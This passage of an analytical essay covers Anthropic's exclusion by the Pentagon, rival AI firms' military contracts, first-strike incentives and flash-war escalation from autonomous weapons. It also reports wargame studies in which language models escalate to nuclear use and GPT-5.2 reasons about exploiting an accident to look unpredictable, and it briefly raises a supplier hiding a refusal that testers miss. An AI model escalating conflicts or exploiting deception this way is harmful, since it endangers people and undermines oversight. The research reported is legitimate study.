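The courts also disagreed about how much the evidence proved. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial version of Claude that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it. The risk is real, because a supplier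 could hide a refusal that testers miss, but it applies to every company that trains a model.

The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,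 2026).

*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill in Congress would prohibit designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would protect a supplier from this penalty, but the Pentagon could still buy from a competitor.

### What the competitors accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The published terms let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, this clause prohibits little that the Pentagon's own rules allow. OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, so a later change in policy would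 not loosen the restriction.

OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater". That seems too harsh on the cloud limit, which would stop a drone that has lost its connection from using the model. But it wouldn't stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for drones that are still connected.

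Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" of its AI on classified systems before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly followed in April with a contract that allows any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, the military should not use Google's AI for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, which is the same flexible standard the Pentagon uses, and Google cannot veto lawful operations.

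Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers' choices and supported Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit.

### Google and Project Maven

Google had once refused a much wider range of military work. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the AI. Google said the work was not for offensive uses, but thousands of employees signed a letter objecting to it, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

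Google's absolute pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. A company's absolute promise is therefore not necessarily more durable than a conditional one, because its managers can withdraw either.

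After Google left Maven, other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. The programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which American forces used against Iran, reportedly with Claude inside it. Google's case differs from Anthropic's because Google left under pressure from its own staff, faced no government penalty, and gave up image analysis, which Anthropic was willing to support.

The Pentagon can easily replace a company that refuses, because it needs only one willing supplier. If five companies make good enough models and each has an 80% chance of refusing a given use, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, it is about 3%. In practice, the companies' decisions are not independent. One company's refusal can encourage employees elsewhere to demand the same, but it also leaves a valuable contract for whichever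 company accepts, much as a state gains by dropping human approval while its rival keeps it.

A company's refusal can still have an effect when a competitor steps in. Switching products takes time, which is why the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. If the company warns that the technology is unreliable, military testers also have a reason to check the replacement for the same fault.

### Conditions nobody can check

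Even a supplier that keeps its contract may not know whether the customer follows the terms. Lin's order describes Anthropic's military usage policy as a purely contractual limit. The company can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it can't change the model or shut it down once it is deployed. The military version records risk scores for requests, but Anthropic has no access to them. If an officer broke the terms, the company would probably find out only from a leak.

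Training the model to refuse wouldn't solve this. Suppose a program sends Claude a list of 20 vehicles with a request to identify the most likely rocket launchers. The request can look identical whether an officer will study the answer or a drone will fly straight at the first vehicle on the list. Refusing blocks analysis that the contract allows, but answering may help with an attack that it forbids. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a refusal could also help the Pentagon justify excluding the supplier.

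Many autonomous weapons, such as ships' guns and radar-hunting munitions, don't need a large language model and run on much simpler software. Models like Claude would suit them badly, because these models normally run in data centres and may take seconds to answer. A ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons therefore doesn't affect most existing ones. It would matter more if armies used such models to run whole drone fleets by reading intelligence and assigning each drone a target.

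For now, language models probably affect more strikes by analysing intelligence and proposing targets than by controlling weapons, and Anthropic's two restrictions don't prevent this. An officer who hurriedly approved whatever Claude suggested would apparently comply with them. A supplier that wanted careful review would have to write limits on reviewers' workload into the contract and have staff with security clearance inspect the review records. That would give the company a larger role in military decisions than the one the Pentagon had just rejected.

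## When do automated weapons reward the side that strikes first?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over contract terms on how the military uses AI in its weapons. Political leaders decide whether to go to war, but the weapons on each side can influence that decision, because a government that expects war may prefer to attack before the enemy does.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed how this can happen even if both governments want peace. In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. The analysis first appeared as a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

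Crisis stability is lacking when a country would gain by attacking first. Schelling compares this to a gunfight in the Old West, where either man can kill the other and the one who draws first usually survives. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling therefore cares more about whether each country could still strike back after an attack than about whether the two are equally strong.

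### The threshold for striking first

A simple calculation shows when fear of an attack makes it worth attacking. Let W be the value of peace to a government, S1 the value of striking first, S2 the value of being struck first, and p the chance that the rival will attack. Striking gives the government S1. Waiting gives it S2 with probability p and W otherwise, so striking is better if

S1 > p × S2 + (1 − p) × W,

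which rearranges to

p > (W − S1) / (W − S2).

The top of the fraction is how much a side loses by attacking when there could have been peace, and the bottom is how much it loses by being attacked. In the table, peace has a value of 0 and the other numbers are invented.

| Situation | S1 | S2 | Striking pays if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | −40 | −100 | 40% |
| Fast autonomous forces make a first strike cheaper | −20 | −100 | 20% |
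| Waiting for human approval makes being struck worse | −40 | −120 | 33% |
| Automatic defences limit the damage | −40 | −60 | 67% |

These differences hardly matter in ordinary times, when the chance of an attack might be 1%. In a crisis where a government puts that chance at 30%, it would strike if its threshold were 20% but not if it were 40%.

In the formula, striking first is worth S1 even if the rival was about to attack anyway. That value is too high if the rival's aircraft have already taken off, because the attacker would bomb empty airfields. Schelling's more general version includes the case where both sides attack at once. If each side loses 70 in that case, the starting threshold rises from 40% to 57%.

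Automatic guns that protect a country's airfields also leave its rival with less to gain from attacking them, so the rival's threshold rises too. But the same guns can protect the country from retaliation after it has attacked. If they improve S1 from −40 to −15 as well as S2 to −60, the threshold is 25%, lower than with no defences. A gun that protects a few aircraft from a surprise attack is therefore less worrying to a rival than a network that could stop most of the weapons the rival had left after a first strike.

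### How fear of the other side's fear matters

Schelling found that two governments that calculate correctly and know the basic risks don't raise their estimates of the danger just because the other side is afraid too. Suppose each has a known 10% chance of attacking for a bad reason, such as a mistake, and has good reason to strike first only if its risk of being attacked is above 40%. Neither has good reason to strike, and each can work out that the same is true of the other, so both risks stay at 10%.

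Suppose there is a 25% chance that one government will attack for a bad reason. If the threshold is 40%, neither government will attack deliberately. If the threshold is 20%, the rival will attack to protect itself, and the first government can foresee this, so it will attack too. A new weapon that lowers the threshold might therefore make no difference for years and then make war nearly certain in a crisis.

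Imperfect warning systems can make two rivals increasingly afraid of each other. Schelling gives the example of a system that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. Without spending more, a government can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same.

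As an invented example, suppose each side starts with a 5% chance of attacking by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in its rival. Each side's chance of attacking settles at 10%. If each adds 0.8 of a point instead, it settles at 25%. If the threshold for striking first is a 20% risk of being attacked, both sides would then have reason to attack on purpose.

A person who must confirm an alarm before the military responds may recognize that a seagull caused it, but may also delay the response to a real bomber. Schelling thought both sides could gain by agreeing to make their systems less sensitive, but this was difficult because neither could observe the other's instructions for interpreting an alarm.

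### Why autonomy might make the first strike more tempting

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons will strengthen the incentive to attack first because they combine three advantages: they don't risk the attacker's soldiers, they can be cheap, and a swarm of them can overwhelm a defence by attacking from many directions. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, which are small enough for fighter jets to release in flight. A drone of that size can carry only a few hundred grams, but that could be enough to damage an antenna or a sensor, or to kill a political leader.

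Two attacks in June 2025 make the danger easier to believe. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine, already at war with Russia, used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian bombers on the ground. Later that month Israel began its war against Iran partly with drones that, according to Israeli officials, its agents had smuggled into the country to destroy air defences and missile launchers. People had planned both attacks well in advance, so the attacks are better evidence for the advantage of using cheap, hidden drones in a surprise attack than for the advantage of removing human approval.

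Requiring human approval does little to hinder an attack on parked aircraft. If 20 officers review 300 aircraft at five minutes each, they finish in 75 minutes, and they can do it the week before, so the attack is still a surprise. Approval is a greater burden when the targets move. An attacker hunting mobile missile launchers can't choose each one in advance, and may have jammed the radio links its officers would need to approve each strike. Drones that find and attack launchers by themselves could then destroy weapons that the other side could otherwise have used to retaliate. Autonomy makes a first strike much more tempting if the drones work well against mobile launchers.

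Some analysts also worry that AI could find missile submarines, which Schelling regarded as reassuring because they were hard to destroy in a first strike. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines but should hope that no such method could be found. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss this worry in relation to AI much more advanced than any military has today. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such a search even if a superintelligent machine conducted it. They add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

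Another argument is that autonomy leaves less warning time. Massing tanks on a border takes weeks, and satellites can see it. Drones in ordinary trucks give no such warning. If they launch 60 kilometres from an airfield and fly at 100 kilometres per hour, the defenders have at most 36 minutes. During the Cold War, bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes, according to Altmann and Sauer. Kempkey and colleagues think that having hours to decide helped the superpowers keep smaller wars from turning into a war between them, and that AI is eroding this safeguard.

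However, the drones in this example are slower than missiles that have existed since the 1950s. The warning is short because nobody saw the preparations, and a human-piloted drone in a truck is just as hard to see. Autonomy adds to the problem by letting an attacker launch more drones than it has pilots, without the radio traffic that might give them away.

Swarms may also be vulnerable before launch. A ship carrying 1,000 drones is a tempting target because one missile could destroy them all, so its commander might want to launch before the missile arrives. In the Cold War the United States could send bombers into the air during an alarm and call them back. Small drones don't have enough power to wait in the air for long, and a drone that keeps its radio off can't receive an order to return. Being able to recall a weapon therefore helps in a crisis even if no person approves its individual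 attacks.

Rendall and colleagues point out that because software is hard for a rival to assess, two governments could also disagree about which of them is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. But a general who doesn't know how well the enemy's automatic defences work may be less willing to risk a first strike.

Horowitz discussed the effect of speed in *When Speed Kills*, a talk at the University of Oxford that shares its title with his 2019 article. According to a summary in *Risky Business*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, he saw a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces, because fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a faster defeat. In the formula, that could both improve S1 and worsen S2. If S1 is −20 and S2 is −120, the threshold is only 17%.

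Altmann and Sauer accept that their escalation mechanisms would not apply against an enemy without autonomous weapons. They also wrote in 2017 that it was unclear how countermeasures, from lasers and microwaves to simple nets, would develop. A swarm that beats today's air defences might make a first strike attractive for a few years, until the other side buys enough cheap guns and nets.

### Forces that survive the first strike

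Cheap autonomous weapons could instead make a first strike less rewarding, because a country can own many and spread them out. Schelling wrote that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 that each had a 10% chance of surviving. Either way, about 200 would be left to strike back.

Larger numbers of missiles can help too. In another of his examples, a country can deter an attack only if at least 100 of its missiles would survive it, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

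| Missiles the country starts with | Share the enemy must destroy | Missiles the enemy needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Half | About 200 |
| 400 | Three-quarters | About 800 |
| 800 | Seven-eighths | About 2,400 |

The enemy needs as many missiles as the country has in the first row, but three times as many in the last. A race to build more weapons can therefore make a surprise attack harder. Schelling warned that this was a simplified case, not a general argument for arms races.

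Drones fit the example if the enemy has to destroy them one at a time. A thousand drones in 200 garages are much harder to destroy than a thousand on one ship. Autonomy also helps, because an enemy can't disable the whole force by destroying its headquarters or jamming its communication links.

Unfortunately, the drones in the garages are also well placed to attack first. Schelling distinguished between weapons that can only punish an attacker and those that can destroy the enemy's own striking force. He thought that only weapons of the second kind gave their owner a reason to go first. Whether the owner could lose the weapon in a surprise attack matters as well:

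| | Hard to destroy before use | Easy to destroy before use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can destroy enemy forces at their bases | Drones hidden near an airfield | Bombers in the open, or a ship full of drones |
| Cannot destroy enemy forces at their bases | Short-range interceptors on many vehicles | One large air-defence site |

Bombers in the open are the most dangerous in a crisis because their owner wants to use them before losing them, and the enemy wants to destroy them before they take off. Hidden drones put less pressure on their owner to strike first but may frighten the enemy. Dispersed interceptors are the most stabilizing of the three because they can survive an attack and don't threaten anyone's bases.

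This question is part of an old debate about whether technology favours attack or defence. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, credits Jervis with the influential claim that cheaper and more effective attacks make wars more likely. Kempkey and colleagues likewise think the effect of new military AI on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether it favours attack or defence.

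The ground war in Ukraine suggests that drones may favour defence. They detect and strike vehicles far behind the front, so an army that gathers tanks for an assault risks losing them before it begins. For long periods the front has moved slowly despite enormous losses. If invading a neighbour means sending tanks through thousands of drones, a first strike on land looks less promising. Most of those drones have had human pilots, however, so Ukraine is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. It is also hard to give one answer for a whole war, because drones struck parked bombers in Operation Spiderweb and can apparently favour the attacker against such targets.

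Automation can also give leaders more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that more autonomous systems, if used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to think in a crisis. But they also warn that automation bias and the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation. For example, software that confirms within a minute that a radar signal is a flock of birds gives leaders more time, but they lose that benefit if they use the time saved to launch sooner.

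### 1914, 1967 and the rarity of pre-emptive war

The First World War is the standard example of military plans rewarding the side that moved first. In 1914 armies had to call up reservists and carry them to the frontier by train. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's army, which was slower to mobilise, was fully ready. The plan also required Germany to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising. Once Russia began its general mobilisation, every day Germany waited made the German plan less likely to work.

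People approved every step. The tsar ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and ordered it again the next day. On 1 August the Kaiser wanted to leave France alone and send the whole army against Russia, but his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a change. The Kaiser had the authority to say no, but his generals had prepared no other plan. Leaders who rely on a preprogrammed swarm could face a similar choice between launching it as planned and not launching it at all.

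Fear of moving second was only one cause of the war, and historians still argue about how much it mattered. Some German generals wanted a war soon because they expected Russia to be much stronger within a few years. That is a motive for *preventive* war, which a government starts because it expects to be weaker later, whereas a government launches a *pre-emptive* attack because it expects to be attacked at any moment. The generals also overestimated the advantage of attacking, and machine guns and trenches soon stopped the advance in the west. Belief in a first-strike advantage can therefore help cause a war even when the advantage is mostly imaginary.

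Striking first gave Israel a real advantage in 1967. Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers from Sinai, moved its army towards Israel and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground within hours. The planes were parked in the open, so the side that attacked first could expect to control the sky for the rest of the war. Israel was also under pressure to act soon because it couldn't keep its reservists away from their jobs for long. It is still disputed whether Egypt was about to attack.

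Israel's government nevertheless took about three weeks to decide. Its cabinet split evenly in late May, chose to wait, and voted for war on 4 June. Egypt and other countries later built concrete shelters for their aircraft, which reduced the reward for repeating the attack. In October 1973 Israel learned hours beforehand that Egypt and Syria would attack, but Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American support. S1 should also account for the diplomatic damage from striking first, which faster weapons don't reduce.

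In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Each also had other important causes. This is good evidence against expecting war whenever weapons favour the attacker.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that preemptive wars should be rare because the advantage of striking first seldom outweighs the cost of war. Imagine two countries that dispute land worth 100, with an even chance of winning a war that would cost each 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning to 55%, each can expect 45 from attacking first, and the range of acceptable divisions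 shrinks from 20 points to 10. If that chance rises above 60%, no division satisfies both.

A small first-strike advantage can therefore contribute to a war without being its main cause. If talks fail because the two sides had only 10 points of room to bargain, historians will probably record a war over land, and it won't be counted with Reiter's three pre-emptive wars. His count also measures how many wars were pre-emptive, not how likely a pre-emptive attack is in a severe crisis. Most of those wars took place before missiles, and all of them before drone swarms. The record gives reason to doubt that autonomous weapons will often cause pre-emptive wars, but even one between nuclear powers could be disastrous.

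### Approving a shot and deciding on war

Unlike an officer approving a shot, a cabinet considering a surprise attack must think about allies, retaliation and whether the enemy really intends to attack. Weapons that fire sooner don't make any of this easier to judge.

A rule that a person must approve each strike wouldn't have prevented the 1967 war, in which human pilots carried out every attack. It wouldn't prevent a surprise drone attack on parked bombers either, since officers could approve all the targets beforehand. The rule affects the decision to go to war indirectly, by changing what each side expects to gain or lose.

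How a human-approval requirement affects the pressure to strike first depends on which weapons it covers. If a ship's crew must approve every shot at an incoming missile, an attack on the ship does more damage, as in the row of the first table where the threshold falls to 33%. Exempting short-range defences avoids this. Requiring approval for attacks on another country's forces makes it harder to hunt mobile launchers in a first strike. Exempting short-range defences while requiring approval for attacks is better for crisis stability than requiring approval for everything or for nothing, provided the rival believes the rule is real.

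The people who approve strikes can also become a target. If every strike needs permission from one headquarters, an enemy might hope to paralyse the whole force by destroying that headquarters first. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. The system was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Horowitz thinks that the less confident leaders are that their country could retaliate after an attack, the more likely it is to use autonomy in its nuclear forces. Conventional forces have a less drastic option, which is to let several officers in different places give approval.

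The decision to attack a target comes closest to being a decision to go to war when leaders authorise a counterattack in advance. A government might order a swarm to attack the enemy's launchers as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. If the sensors are wrong, the software's first engagement could start a war that no leader chose at that moment, and the enemy's machines might respond before anyone could explain the mistake. Requiring human approval would matter a great deal in this case, but it would have to come from someone with the authority to decide on war, which a lieutenant watching a drone's camera doesn't have.

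## Could opposing machines escalate a fight before people can stop it?

Two automated forces could also start fighting when neither government wants to attack. In what Scharre calls a "flash war", each side's weapons follow rules that make sense on their own, but every response triggers another, and the exchange grows faster than people can follow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared the danger to stock trading, where nobody can step in within milliseconds. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, describes conflicts in which humans have no way to "call a timeout".

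No publicly known battle has escalated this way. The case for taking the risk seriously rests on reasoning about how such weapons would interact, a comparison with financial markets, and wargames.

### Three sensible rules at a disputed border

Imagine two countries, North and South, that dispute a border and have placed automatic weapons along it. The weapons follow three rules:

- South's gun shoots down any drone over South's territory that doesn't identify itself.
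- North's rocket launchers fire at any weapon that has attacked North's drones or troops.
- South's rocket launchers fire at any weapon that has attacked South's drones or troops.

One morning, jamming pushes one of North's patrol drones off course. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | The drone crosses the border |
| 20 s | South's gun shoots it down |
| 35 s | North's sensors locate the gun, and a launcher fires at it |
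| 50 s | South's radar traces the rockets, and South fires at the launcher |
| 65 s | North's radar traces South's rockets, and a second launcher fires back |
| 80 s | North's first rockets kill the gun's crew |
| 95 s | South's rockets kill soldiers beside North's first launcher |
| 4 min | Duty officers on both sides get their first reports |
| 12 min | The two commanders speak by telephone |

Each rule is defensible, because a border needs air defence and an army that fires back quickly loses fewer soldiers to the next salvo. The rules cause trouble in combination, which neither army could test because neither had the other's software. When the officers check their records, North's officers will see that South fired first, while South's will see that North crossed the border first and killed first.

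Whether the exchange grows or dies out depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If each provokes an average of 1.5 in reply, and a reply takes 15 seconds, the tenth round of replies comes two and a half minutes after the first shot and contains about 58 shots, bringing the total to about 170. If each shot provokes an average of only 0.75 in reply, the two sides fire about four shots altogether and stop.

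Human approval could both slow the exchange and stop it from growing. If officers take five minutes over each reply, only two replies happen in the first ten minutes. If they also reject half of the proposed shots, the average falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the exchange fades away. Rejecting just over a third would be enough in this example, so even rather careless review could stop a spiral. But automation bias might lead officers to accept everything the software proposes, which would slow the exchange without shrinking it. Officers will probably reject fewer shots as the fight goes on, because after the first minute the attacks on their troops are real.

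### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre compares this risk to the "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Prices were already falling that afternoon when an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes.

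The investigators' report on the crash gave a large role to the selling program as well as to high-frequency algorithms, so the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law simplifies a little too much when it says they found the algorithms to be the primary drivers. The interaction between the programs is the important part for the comparison with war. Selling in proportion to volume is a reasonable way to avoid disturbing a market, unless other programs generate a lot of volume by trading among themselves.

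The selling eased after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices. Armies have no such automatic halt, and they cannot reverse deaths afterwards. An exchange can stop everyone at once because every order passes through it, but no authority can switch off both North's and South's launchers. As Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018), battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators have installed in markets.

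In other ways, a battle is safer than a market. A computer can sell the same contract thousands of times a minute, but a crew has to reload its rocket launcher. If North and South have 200 rockets ready between them, the exchange in the example would use them up in less than three minutes. Rockets can cross 15 kilometres in under a minute, but a tank brigade may need hours to reach the border. The result would be a very violent skirmish, and leaders would still have to decide whether to turn it into a war.

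The skirmish would make that decision harder, since dozens of soldiers might be dead and the public might demand revenge. But something else would also have to push the two countries towards war. A RAND study for the US Air Force found that individual technologies typically enable deterrence failures but aren't their main cause. RAND considered the risk greatest when several technologies together aggravate older sources of conflict. A flash war between two countries with a disputed border fits that finding better than one between countries with no quarrel.

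### A wargame with adjustable autonomy

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. The report used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. The players had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

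Players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. A threat is harder to dismiss when the force behind it will fire automatically, much like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz reported experimental evidence in 2025 that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, the setting that makes a threat believable also removes the person who could stop the weapon from carrying it out by mistake. It is less clear how this would work outside a game, where an enemy can't see the setting and may not believe an announcement about it.

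The study also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that matter in deterrence, especially those meant to de-escalate. South might switch off its radars and pull its launchers back to show that it wants to stop, but North's software might register only that the targets had moved.

RAND called its report exploratory, and a single wargame can't show how often such escalation would occur. People also designed the game to include autonomous systems and decided how those systems would respond. The game is good evidence that experienced players can be surprised by the effects of settings they chose, but not that real weapons would behave the same way.

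### Language models as heads of state

Several researchers have had AI systems play national leaders in simulated conflicts. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera of the Georgia Institute of Technology and his colleagues tested commercial AI systems in the kind of wargames people use to test strategy, Discover reported. In each simulation, copies of one language model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious reason. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now mainly of historical interest.

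In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played the others and itself. On every turn, each side publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

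| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The percentages for all-out war come from one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war, but both of GPT-5.2's cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. With a small probability, the game replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

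The accidents in Payne's study are the part closest to a flash war, because the opponent sees an attack and can't tell that it was a mistake. The models did not always try to explain their accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could exploit this belief. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

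League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version just a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered.

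Payne's results give some support to their suspicion that a game's design drives the escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. League and Dawson cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but in his account of nuclear escalation, that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which can be as mild as raising an alert.

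Running more games might not settle the matter. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, where weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation. A model that repeats history like this may escalate in a nuclear game because its training texts contain many stories and theories about escalation.

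Comparing models with people helps to detect such biases. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Payne summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. But the experts' choices don't show what leaders do in a real nuclear crisis, and there have been too few such crises to establish that.

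A language model playing a head of state is very different from the software that controls a weapon's fire. The gun on South's border compares a radar track with a few criteria. It can't take its country's reputation into account or choose a nuclear campaign from a menu. The model writes several paragraphs about the crisis before each move, and one move may represent days of real time. These simulations are relevant to whether leaders should take advice from a language model after a skirmish has begun, but they provide almost no evidence about whether two air-defence systems would start one.

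### Nobody goes to war over a drone

There is also evidence that uncrewed weapons can make a crisis less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains such differences. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone in the scenario given to four teams, while the other three were told that a similar aircraft and its crew of four had been lost.

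| | Lost a drone | Lost a crewed aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Teams that recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |

Seven teams is a small sample, but if the kind of aircraft had made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

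The teams' discussions suggest why. Teams that lost a drone joked about it and worried that strikes would start a war. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. To deter further attacks, they instead proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, sanctions or a show of force. Teams that lost a crew spoke about retaliation and bringing home the bodies.

All the players were American, and real political leaders might respond differently. The game also covered only one loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke a stronger response if they seriously weaken a country's forces. Attackers may also shoot down drones more often if they know that retaliation is unlikely, as he found in another wargame. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to strikes 60% of the time and the loss of a drone 10% of the time. Using drones would then lead to fewer strikes unless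 the enemy shot down more than six times as many drones as it would crewed aircraft.

These results are less reassuring when weapons fire automatically, as in the border example. North's first loss was a drone, so its officers would probably have let the matter rest or sent a protest. But North's launcher fired automatically 15 seconds later, before anyone could decide that a drone wasn't worth retaliating over. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found came from people, and an automatic weapon will hold fire in the same situation only if its designers wrote that into its rules. They could do so quite easily, by allowing automatic return fire when an attack threatens soldiers but not when it destroys a drone.

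### Petrov and the value of a pause

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. "I would not trust the computer," he later said of his decision. He was not sure, but he reported that the alarm was false, and he was right. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile engines.

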